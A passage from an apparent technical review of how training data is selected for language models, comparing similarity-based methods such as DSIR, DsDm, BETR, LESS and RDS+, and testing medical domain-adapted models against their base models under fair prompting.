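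If the four topics in AG News are equally common, always giving the same answer would score 10. GPT-2 scored 13 before fine-tuning. On eight of the ten targets that improved most, its score was close to or below Chan et al.'s figure for guessing. Much of the improvement on these targets could come from GPT-2 no longer giving nearly the same answer every time. That can't explain all of it, because random guessing on AG News would score about 25, and the median score across sources was 42.

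A different way of scoring answers gives stronger evidence. Normally the model picks the answer that is most probable given the input. Min and colleagues (2021) also tried the reverse, picking the answer that makes the input most probable. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

and they set *P*(*y*) to the same value for every answer. An answer therefore can't win just because the model finds it likely whatever the input is. This is how GPT-2 Large did with each method, always with examples in the prompt:

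| Method | Small datasets | Classification | Question answering | Entailment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scoring | 38.2 | 37.4 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| Normal scoring after training on 5,000 web-table tasks | 43.7 | 46.1 | 42.3 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| Reverse scoring, no fine-tuning | 43.1 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 39.9 | 45.4 |

Reverse scoring, which requires no training, produced almost the same improvement as fine-tuning on the web tables in three of the five groups, a smaller one in question answering and a larger one in entailment. GPT-2 evidently had most of the ability already, but the normal scoring method didn't reveal it. The simplest explanation is that the web tables taught GPT-2 to use that ability, which would also explain why their subject mattered so little.

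Chan and colleagues don't report reverse scoring, so it's unclear whether training on web tables would improve its results. Training on curated datasets did improve them, raising the average for the small datasets from 43.1 to 49.1.

### Is it only the format?

One version of this explanation is that the model learns the format of a few-shot prompt, in which inputs and outputs alternate and the model has to continue with an output like the earlier ones. Chan and colleagues say their training can be seen as adaptation to this format.

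The main support comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the labels in the prompt with random ones, so a glowing review might be marked "negative". If models learnt the task from the examples, their scores should have fallen sharply. Across 26 datasets, most models lost at most five points, and the model trained with the MetaICL method lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points.

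In another test, they gave that model random sentences from an unrelated corpus, paired with random labels from the task. With normal scoring, it kept 95% of the benefit of real examples on classification and 82% on multiple-choice tasks. When they gave it only a list of labels, most of the benefit disappeared. Min and colleagues (2022) suggest that this kind of training leads a model to rely on simple cues such as format, because the relation between inputs and labels is harder to learn. Their model had trained on NLP datasets, though, not web tables. They also note larger losses in some cases, up to nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial news.

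Chan et al.'s appendix also tests web tables on the FLEX benchmark, where the starting model had already trained on question answering and every target has a multiple-choice format. Training on web tables raised the model's average score only from 69.3 to 70.7, while training on FLEX's own training tasks raised it to 77.9. On SNLI, the entailment task, the model scored 55.8 without extra training, 56.5 with web tables and 80.9 with FLEX's tasks. Chan et al. attribute the difference to the overlap in domain and type between FLEX's training and test tasks, which is by design. So once a model can handle the format, web tables seem to add little, while similar tasks still add a lot.

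In the CrossFit benchmark, the model (BART-Base) trains on the target's few examples instead of receiving them in a prompt. Training it on web tables beforehand raised its average score from 46.7 to 47.8, but 13 of the 20 targets got worse. Three targets gained more than ten points each, and the average over the other 17 fell by 0.9. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the benefit depends on few-shot prompts. But two of the three large gains were on Amazon and Yelp reviews, which also improved a lot in the main experiment. The prompt format can't explain these two gains, though Yelp's starting score of 40.6 is low enough that failed training runs might explain its gain.

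Format alone also can't explain why sources differed so much, because all the web-table sources use the same format and some were nearly useless. Min and colleagues (2021) found a similar difference between two sets of 13 NLP datasets. Fine-tuning on the varied set gave an average of 45.6, while fine-tuning on the other, limited to sentiment, topics and hate speech, gave 38.8. The average without fine-tuning was 38.2. Their result also conflicts with Chan et al.'s finding that diversity matters little.

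Ordinary text can also improve few-shot learning, even without pairs of inputs and outputs. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched 2.5 million passages from the pretraining data of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, for those whose gradients pointed in the same direction as the gradients of few-shot prompts. They then continued pretraining the model on fewer than 2,000 of these passages. It scored 64.7 on a spam-detection task, compared with 46.6 when random passages were used. Scores without examples in the prompt hardly changed, so the benefit was specific to few-shot learning.

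The selected passages were no closer in domain to the targets than random ones. There was no significant difference for five of the six tasks, and for film reviews the selected passages were further away. They contained more rare words than the random passages, and distant context helped less in predicting the next word. Han and colleagues suggest that such text forces a model to work out which parts of a long context matter. If that's right, useful web tables may teach the same skill and not only a format. This would also fit the failure of the repetitive cookie tables.

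Shuffling the outputs within each web table before training would test the format explanation directly, but Chan and colleagues didn't try this. The examples would keep their format, but the model would have nothing else to learn from them. If the gains survived, the format explanation would be right.

### Narrow data and newer models

Later studies don't repeat the experiment, but several find broad effects from narrow data. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a single kind of task, such as writing poems from titles or solving maths word problems, makes it follow instructions more generally. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) gave models the first half of random web texts and trained them on continuations written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models learnt to follow instructions even though the data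 contained no instructions.

Like GPT-2 with few-shot prompts, these models probably had most of the ability before fine-tuning. But the continuations came from models that already followed instructions, so some of those models' way of answering may have carried over. The data also improved some instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to models that have never learnt how to respond.

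The closest successor to UnpredicTable is *MachineLearningLM* (2025), which further trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct only on artificial tables. The model's accuracy on real tables from finance, biology, healthcare and other fields rose by about 15 points on average. With 16 examples in the prompt, it rose from 53.9% to 63.1%, about the same as a random forest, a standard method for tables that works without a language model. Similar text can't explain the gain, since the artificial tables had no real subject matter, but task similarity can, since the source and target tasks were both to predict one column from the others.

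A later paper, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), also found that more data doesn't necessarily help. The five models it tested answered factual questions best after fine-tuning on 240 examples, and often did significantly worse with more.

Other recent results are less favourable to broad gains. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) used invented facts, which the models couldn't already know. Models often failed to draw simple conclusions from facts they had learnt in fine-tuning, and generally did better with the same facts in the prompt. This is compatible with Chan et al.'s results if narrow fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, because new facts have to come from the training data.

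*The Magic Correlations* (2026) examined how the mixture of pretraining data affects benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. Mixtures that raised one benchmark score often lowered others of the same kind, so a gain on HellaSwag didn't reliably mean better commonsense reasoning. In Chan et al.'s experiments, by contrast, very different sources raised scores on the same targets. This may be partly because GPT-2 was failing on many of those targets in the same way, and almost any suitable data could correct that failure.

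## Choosing training data by its resemblance to the target

Most of the experiments so far compared ready-made sources, such as a corpus, a labelled dataset or the tables from one website. Developers more often have one enormous pool of mixed data and must choose which documents or examples to train on. If similarity to the target predicts usefulness, the most similar items in the pool should work better than the same number picked at random. Gururangan and colleagues tried this on a small scale with nearest neighbours, which worked barely better than random sentences. Later methods select from far larger pools and define similarity in several ways, and their results range from no improvement over random selection to a clear one.

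### Matching word counts

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, selected text for the eight tasks in Gururangan et al.'s study. Their pool was The Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text, cut into 1.6 billion examples of 128 words. Their method, DSIR, counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. A fixed rule sorts these into 10,000 buckets, so unrelated words sometimes share one. DSIR then estimates how common each bucket is in the target text ($p_j$) and in the pool ($q_j$). An example with $z_j$ words or pairs from bucket *j* gets the weight

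$$w = \prod_j \left( \frac{p_j}{q_j} \right)^{z_j}$$

Suppose "protein" is ten times as common in the target as in the pool, "guitar" is a tenth as common, and everything else is equally common in both. An example that contains "protein" twice has a weight of 100, and one that contains "protein" and "guitar" once each has a weight of 1. DSIR draws examples at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, which keeps more variety than taking only the examples with the highest weights. Counting words takes so little compute that selecting 100 million documents took 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

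For each task, Xie and colleagues used the unlabelled training texts as the target, selected 25 million examples, and continued pretraining RoBERTa on them before fine-tuning. They compared this with the same amount of training on random examples and with Gururangan et al.'s published DAPT models. Each score is an average over five seeds:

| Further pretraining | ACL-ARC | SciERC | ChemProt | RCT | HyperPartisan | AGNews | Helpfulness | IMDB | Average |
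|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 93.4 | 65.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 |
| Random text | 67.5 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 68.2 | 94.5 | 82.6 |
| DAPT | 71.8 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 68.2 | 95.1 | 83.5 |
| DSIR | 72.9 | 80.4 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 69.0 | 94.6 | 83.8 |

DSIR beat random selection by 1.2 points on average and did about as well as DAPT, without a hand-collected corpus. But more than half of the gain over random selection came from ACL-ARC, which has 139 test examples. The average gain over the other seven tasks was 0.6 points. Most of that came from ChemProt, where the gain was 2.4 points, well beyond the variation between seeds.

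The experiments in the table also partly repeat the 2020 study. DAPT raised RoBERTa's average by 1.3 points here, compared with 2.75 originally, mainly because the gain on ACL-ARC fell from 12.4 points to 5.0. Random text raised seven of the eight scores, whereas text from a single distant domain usually lowered scores in Gururangan et al.'s control. This supports the suspicion that much of the harm in that control came from using narrow text, and that extra text isn't harmful just because it wasn't chosen for relevance.

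Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the seven tasks it had not been adapted to. The average score was 82.9 when the text had been selected for the other task in the same domain, 81.2 when it had been selected for a task in another domain, and 82.6 when it was random. Same-domain text was therefore only 0.3 points better than random text, while text from another domain was 1.4 points worse. One pairing cut the HyperPartisan score by 30%. If that pairing crossed domains, it alone lowered the cross-domain average by about half a point.

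To test whether closer text gives better scores in general, they measured how far each selection method moved the word distribution towards the target:

$$\text{KL reduction} = D_{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{random}) - D_{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{selected})$$

Across eight selection methods, the correlation between this quantity and the average score was 0.82. That is strong support for word-level similarity, but several of the methods are variants of DSIR, the eight average scores span only 1.2 points, and scores vary most between methods on ACL-ARC and HyperPartisan, the two tasks with tiny test sets. Xie and colleagues describe what they match as "a superficial word-level overlap", but a version that used a neural network's representations did no better.

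### Estimating each document's effect

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, set similarity aside and estimated what each piece of text does to the model's loss on the target. They treat the loss on a target example *x*, after training on a subset *S* of the pool, as a sum with one term for each piece of text:

$$L_x(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} \theta_{x,i}$$

If $\theta_{x,i}$ is low, training on piece *i* tends to reduce the loss on target example *x*. DsDm averages these values over the target examples and selects the pieces with the lowest averages. Adding up the effects of the pieces assumes that each piece has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. Siboni and Rostami measured similar effects for eight types of task by fine-tuning on many mixtures. Measuring them this way is impossible for a pool of 217 million pieces of web text, so Engstrom and colleagues approximate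 the effects from gradients in four small models with 125 million parameters each.

Engstrom and colleagues tested DsDm on four targets: SQuAD, trivia questions from *Jeopardy!*, problems about algorithms, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. DsDm beat random selection on all four. Given the same target examples, DSIR and a classifier trained to recognise target-like text did not consistently beat random selection on SQuAD or the algorithm problems. They matched DsDm only on LAMBADA, the only target made up of plain text without instructions. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that word counts do not capture how instructions define a task.

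For SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, DSIR selected similar encyclopaedic prose, including a passage on the Greek Old Testament. DsDm instead selected an advertisement for leather sofas, with a question about what style the reader wants, and a dictionary entry for "adventurer". Neither resembles SQuAD in subject or style, but both pair something like a question with something like an answer. The text DsDm selected for some of the other targets often looked like nonsense.

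In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters for general use. DsDm selected text for SQuAD, *Jeopardy!* and LAMBADA together, while DSIR and the classifier followed their usual practice of matching "high-quality" text such as Wikipedia and books. These are average accuracies on 15 benchmarks, three in each category:

| Benchmarks | Random | Classifier | DSIR | DsDm | Random, larger model, twice the compute |
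|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

DsDm matched a model trained with twice the compute. Its gains were in reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories that SQuAD and *Jeopardy!* belong to, so resemblance between tasks still mattered, unlike resemblance between texts. DSIR did worse than random text almost entirely because of the symbolic problems, such as matching brackets. On the other 12 benchmarks, DSIR and random text were level.

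Neither DSIR nor the classifier beat random selection when Engstrom and colleagues gave them the same three target benchmarks as DsDm. Using Wikipedia and books as the target therefore does not fully explain the weak similarity results.

Xie and colleagues had also used DSIR to match text to Wikipedia and books. BERT-sized models that they trained from scratch on the selected text averaged 82.3 on GLUE, compared with 80.3 for random text. The pools may explain part of the disagreement. A random sample of The Pile contains a lot of computer code and mathematical markup, which is little use for GLUE's ordinary English sentences, and DSIR removes it. Engstrom et al. selected from C4, an already cleaned web collection, so there was less unsuitable text to remove. The tests also differed. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their models on each task, which lets a model learn what the task requires,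 while the benchmarks in the table involve no fine-tuning.

### Matching individual benchmark questions

The strongest results for similarity in pretraining come from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025). Its method, BETR, embeds benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents as vectors. For each question, it ranks all the documents by cosine similarity, and it scores each document by its best rank across the questions. It then trains a fast classifier to predict which documents are in the top 10% and uses it to sort the whole pool. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, not the test sets used for evaluation.

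Mizrahi and colleagues trained over 500 models and expressed the results as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that a model reaches the same score with half the training compute. When BETR targeted the ten benchmarks used for evaluation, its multiplier was 4.7 over unfiltered text (equivalent to random selection). Over the best existing filters, which select for general quality, the multiplier was between 1.8 and 2.8.

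They also built a separate training set for each benchmark. This table gives some of the scores for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark targeted | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
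| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

On each of these four benchmarks, the best score came from the text selected for it. The differences are large. On MMLU's four-option exam questions, the models trained on text selected for HellaSwag or WinoGrande hardly beat guessing. General quality can't explain this pattern, because the same text is best for one benchmark and among the worst for another. Five of the ten single-benchmark selections had a lower overall average than the 56.0 for unfiltered text.

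The benefit also varied by task. The multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word in a sentence refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. For example, a page about photosynthesis contains facts that a science question needs, whereas the text that helps a model learn how pronouns work isn't concentrated in any particular kind of page.

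Matching benchmarks succeeded here after failing for Engstrom and colleagues, possibly in part because BETR matches individual questions. Replacing the questions with one average vector per benchmark lowered the overall score from 62.2 to 59.5, and using a single average for all ten benchmarks lowered it to 58.3. An average can lie in a region that none of the questions occupies. Vu et al.'s TextEmb also reduces a whole dataset to one average, so it may lose useful information in the same way.

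Averaging can't be the full explanation, because even the cruder versions beat unfiltered text. A classifier trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages, much like the one that failed in the DsDm experiments, scored 59.7. Mizrahi and colleagues used larger models and a much less filtered pool, and either could explain the remaining difference.

### Word counts with a better scoring rule

BETR's success might suggest that selection needs a measure of meaning, but Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, got similar gains from single words. They compare the word distribution of a benchmark, *Q*, with that of a training corpus, *P*:

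$$H(Q, P) = -\sum_w Q(w) \log P(w)$$

The value is low when the corpus gives plenty of probability to the benchmark's words. Their filter calculates how *H* would change if each document were missing, and discards the documents that raise it most. They kept the best 20% of two large web collections, selecting for seven benchmarks together, and trained models from scratch on 70 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These are the results for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each pair gives accuracy for models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds:

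| Selection | *H* for the seven targets, in bits | Seven target benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.32 | 59.1 / 62.8 | 42.6 / 44.9 |
| DSIR | 11.20 | 60.2 / 62.8 | 41.1 / 43.4 |
| Word-distribution filter | 10.93 | 61.9 / 64.6 | 43.4 / 45.6 |

The filter beat random selection by about two points on its targets. DSIR had the same targets and also relies on word counts, but it gained one point in the smaller model and nothing in the larger. Kim and colleagues attribute much of DSIR's shortfall to a bias over document length. DSIR multiplies one ratio per word, so doubling a document's length with the same mix of words squares its weight, for example from 100 to 10,000. Xie et al.'s examples were all the same length, which would have hidden the problem. BETR also did worse than the word-distribution filter in three of four comparisons.

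So a similarity method can fail because of how it combines the evidence, even when similar text is useful. When Kim and colleagues varied the share of documents kept from the other collection, DCLM, accuracy on the targets rose almost linearly as *H* fell, by about 14 points per bit.

Copied benchmark questions don't explain most of the gain. When the researchers removed DCLM documents that overlapped with the benchmarks and repeated the selection and training, 3.4 of the original 4.1 points remained. But the benchmarks score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability, and matching their vocabulary may improve those probabilities without teaching the model much. GPT-2's low scores before training on web tables had a similar cause. Word distributions also did not predict which corpus would be better for grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English.

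*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selects documents that activate the same neurons in the model as the target does, rather than documents with similar words. It reports an average improvement of 4.9% over random selection and 2.4% over FineWeb-Edu.

### Fine-tuning examples: gradients against surface resemblance

For fine-tuning, the pool consists of instructions with answers, and the developer usually has only a few examples of the target task. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) argue in *LESS* that text similarity is the wrong criterion for selecting this data. The paper, which Gururangan co-wrote, cites his 2020 study as an example of selecting by "surface form features".

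LESS starts from what one training step does. A step on example *z*, with learning rate η, moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss on *z*. The resulting change in the loss on a target example *z′* is approximately

$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta \, \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

If a model has two parameters and its gradients are (3, 1) on the training data and (2, −1) on the target task, their dot product is 5, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the target loss by about 0.05. If the dot product were negative, the step would raise the loss. Dery and colleagues used this dot product to weight whole bodies of text. Unlike TaskEmb, the dot product keeps the sign of each gradient.

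LESS makes this practical for language models with two changes. It uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product, which favours short answers because long ones tend to have small average gradients. It also compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, after brief warm-up training on a random 5% of the pool.

Xia and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for three targets: MMLU, TyDiQA (answering questions from passages in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning problems). The scores are for Llama-2-7B. BM25 is a search-engine formula based on shared words, and RDS compares the model's internal representations of two examples.

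| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| RDS | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| The whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points, while DSIR and RDS did worse than random on all three targets. An example from TyDiQA suggests why. Given a question and passage in Bengali, BM25 and RDS selected Bengali examples of other tasks, filling in missing words and detecting hate speech, while LESS selected an English example of answering a question from a passage. BM25 and RDS had matched the domain, and LESS the task. This is a single hand-picked case, but the low TyDiQA scores for DSIR and RDS fit the same explanation.

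Computing the gradients took considerable time, 48 hours on one high-end processor, but developers can reuse them for new targets. They can also use a smaller model to compute the gradients. Even a model of 14 million parameters, which could not do the tasks itself, selected useful data for models up to hundreds of times larger.

### Representations in a larger pool

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about representations. They tested nine methods on seven targets, first with a pool of 200,000 examples and then with the full 5.8 million from which it came. Each method selected 10,000 examples per target. The table gives average scores for Llama-2-7B:

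| Method | What it compares with the target | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, equal numbers from each dataset | Nothing | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| LESS | Gradients | 44.2 | – |
| NV-Embed | Vectors from a large embedding model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR | Vectors from a small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | The model's own representations | 46.4 | 50.5 |

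RDS+ performed best in both pools. LESS required too much compute to run on the larger pool, since it would have needed to calculate gradients for 5.8 million examples three times. Methods that ignored the target and chose examples by how difficult they were for the model scored below random selection in both pools.

RDS and RDS+ use the same idea, but RDS did worse than random selection and RDS+ did best overall. Two differences may explain the gap. RDS represents an example by the model's internal vector for its last token, while RDS+ averages the vectors for all tokens, giving later ones more weight, so it captures more of the example. Ivison and colleagues also select training examples for each target example in turn, which prevents a few target examples from dominating the selection. A poor result for one method based on representations may therefore not apply to others.

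The averages also overstate how consistently RDS+ beats LESS. Most of the 2.2-point difference comes from one target, writing computer programs, on which LESS scored 19.6, well below random selection. On TyDiQA, which Xia and colleagues had used to argue for LESS, LESS still beat RDS+, 57.5 to 52.3.

A larger pool should make similarity more useful, because the nearest example to the target in 5.8 million is likely to be nearer than the nearest in 200,000. RDS+ did improve with the larger pool, but mostly on two targets. Its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and from 42.3 to 53.5 on AlpacaEval, which rates open-ended answers to user requests. The other five targets gained only 0.8 points on average, presumably because the smaller pool already had enough suitable data for them. NV-Embed got worse with the larger pool, chiefly because its AlpacaEval score fell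 from 24.0 to 10.9. A larger pool also contains more unsuitable examples that a particular measure rates as similar to the target.

The benefit of RDS+ also depends on how much data is selected. When it chose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, RDS+ scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 50.8 for training on the entire pool. Counting the computation spent on selection, Ivison and colleagues found RDS+ more efficient than training on additional random data only for sets of roughly this size or larger.

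*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) improves the representations further. Its methods beat RDS+ by 0.7 to 1.5 points when selecting 70,000 or 100,000 examples from a pool of 2 million.

### The same selection rule for every measure

LESS and RDS+ differ in both how they pick examples and what they compare, so neither study isolates the effect of the similarity measure. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) used the same selection rule for gradients, RDS+ and GTR vectors. For each measure, they ordered a pool of examples by distance from the target, divided it into ten bands, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. If a measure predicts which examples are useful for training, the loss on the target examples should rise steadily from the nearest band to the farthest.

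When similarity was measured with gradients, data closer to the target gave lower loss on all five targets. With RDS+ and GTR the relation was weak or inconsistent, and on some targets the farthest band gave the lowest loss. The derivation of LESS would predict this difference, because gradient similarity estimates the change in loss directly, while similarity of meaning need not be related to that change.

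However, a lower loss did not reliably mean better answers. In the nearest band, examples chosen with GTR gave higher test scores than those chosen with gradients on four of the five targets, despite a much higher loss. Xia and colleagues had warned of this. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to one reference answer, but a model can give a correct answer in different words.

With larger selections, gradients gave the best scores on three targets and RDS+ was best on school mathematics. Random selection was competitive on programming. When Nayak and colleagues switched to another pool, RDS+ and GTR matched or beat gradients on test scores. The ranking of these measures evidently depends on the data available, so the disagreement between Xia et al. and Ivison et al. is less surprising.

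Nayak and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the test loss, much like Ben-David et al.'s bound for domains. Leaving out sampling error, it is

$$L_T \le W_1(S, Q) + W_1(Q, T) + L_S + \tilde{\lambda}$$

*S* is the selected set, *Q* the target examples that guide selection, and *T* the test set. $W_1$ is the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Selection by similarity reduces only the first term. The second is large if the guiding examples don't represent the test set, which is a real risk with TyDiQA, where LESS had nine examples. $L_S$ is the training loss, which noisy data raises, and $\tilde{\lambda}$ is large if no single model can do well on all three sets. The proof assumes a simpler kind of loss than language models use, so the bound is a guide to what can go wrong, not a guarantee.

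The possible advantage of selecting by similarity over choosing at random shrinks as the selection grows, because the best matches run out. If a pool of 200,000 examples has 1,000 closely related ones, a selection of 500 can consist entirely of them, but in a selection of 10,000 they make up at most a tenth. Nayak et al.'s experiments mostly show this decline between 500 and 10,000 examples.

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) combines a ranking by gradients with a ranking by meaning, on the grounds that gradients alone give unstable results when the same content is worded differently. If so, gradients are also sensitive to surface form, a problem LESS was meant to avoid.

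### When the target isn't known in advance

All of these methods require examples of the target tasks. Developers of general-purpose models don't know every future task, and selecting data to fit known tasks closely can make the model worse at others. BETR showed this trade-off at a larger scale, with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model trained on data selected to match the ten evaluation benchmarks averaged 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for a general quality filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the same model scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for the quality filter.

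Mizrahi and colleagues then reversed the roles, selecting text for the 39 benchmarks and testing on the ten. They compared this with selecting text that resembles particular domains:

| What the selected text resembles | Average on the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unfiltered) | 56.0 |
| Code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 52.6 |
| Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 56.3 |
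| Instructions with answers, and simple explanations from Reddit | 60.2 |
| DeepMind Mathematics, a set of maths questions with answers | 60.4 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Selecting text that resembles Wikipedia gave no benefit, in line with Engstrom et al.'s results. Targeting mathematics questions helped almost as much as targeting the 39 benchmarks, although most of the ten evaluation benchmarks have nothing to do with mathematics. The targets in the three best rows all consist largely of questions with answers, so the selected web pages may have helped because of their form more than their subject. Stack Exchange is an exception, perhaps because so much of it is about programming. Variety also helped, since scores rose steadily from five target benchmarks to 39, although five did no better than one.

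How selective a developer should be depends on model size. With small training budgets, BETR worked best when it kept only the top 3% of the pool, but at about a thousand times the compute, keeping 30% was better. Larger models can apparently learn from less relevant text that wouldn't help a small one, so close matching is less valuable for the largest training runs.

To select fine-tuning data when the target tasks are unknown, Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to find examples resembling the difficult user requests in the Arena Hard benchmark. With Llama-2-7B, this scored 50.4 on the seven tasks, close to the 50.9 from matching the tasks themselves. With the newer Llama 3.1 and a different pool, it averaged 67.3, well below both random selection (about 74.7) and matching the tasks (76.1). Its AlpacaEval score of 84.5 was the highest of any method, but its SQuAD score was only 66.3, compared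 with 87.4 for balanced random data. Matching Arena Hard probably selected examples with long, conversational answers, whereas SQuAD requires a few words copied exactly from a passage.

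## Medical language models: the domain claim tested on larger models

Training on text from the target's domain helps only if the model still has something to learn from it. RoBERTa-base, which DAPT improved in 2020, was a small model that researchers then fine-tuned on each task. Later models are many times larger, have trained on far more text, and usually answer from a prompt without fine-tuning. Medicine is a good test of whether DAPT still helps such models, because developers have released medical versions of many open general models, so anyone can compare a medical model with the exact model it was built from.

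### Matched pairs and separate prompts

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* for seven medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions drawn from medical exams, research abstracts and the nine medical subjects in MMLU.

Earlier evaluations had often compared a medical model with an unrelated one, or given both models the same prompt. Sharing a prompt matters because small changes in format can alter a model's accuracy a lot, and the best format for one model is rarely the best for another. Jeong and colleagues therefore chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined eleven formats, ten random and one default, with ten sets of three worked examples. For each model and dataset, they kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on validation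 questions. If a medical model's developers recommended a format, Jeong and colleagues used it and varied only the examples.

They then tested whether each difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They drew questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, and recalculated the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, they counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of the differences lay entirely above zero, a loss if it lay entirely below, and a tie otherwise.

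Across the seven pairs, the medical model won on an average of 12.1% of datasets, tied on 49.8% and lost on 38.2%. Two further medical models, which also take images, did no better. The table gives each language model's number of wins, ties and losses, calculated from the published percentages. In the last column, both models in a pair used the prompt chosen for the medical one.

| Medical model | Built from | Separate prompts | Medical model's prompt for both |
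|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 / 9 / 0 | 5 / 8 / 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 / 9 / 4 | 0 / 13 / 0 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 / 7 / 4 | 6 / 5 / 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 1 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 9 / 0 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0 / 3 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 5 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6 / 7 / 0 | 0 / 13 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 / 1 / 12 | 1 / 6 / 6 |
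| All | | 11 / 44 / 34 | 21 / 57 / 11 |

Using the medical model's prompt for both models nearly doubled the medical models' wins and cut their losses by two-thirds. Clinical-Camel went from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses. Apart from the worked examples, the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel on one MMLU subject differed from Llama-2's mainly in punctuation, such as an equals sign instead of a colon after "Question".

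Ignoring chance makes the gains look even larger. With no worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons under the fair procedure. When Jeong and colleagues tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any higher score as a win, the figure rose to 70.5%. This second procedure is common practice, so a developer could have reported from the same models that medical pretraining usually helps.

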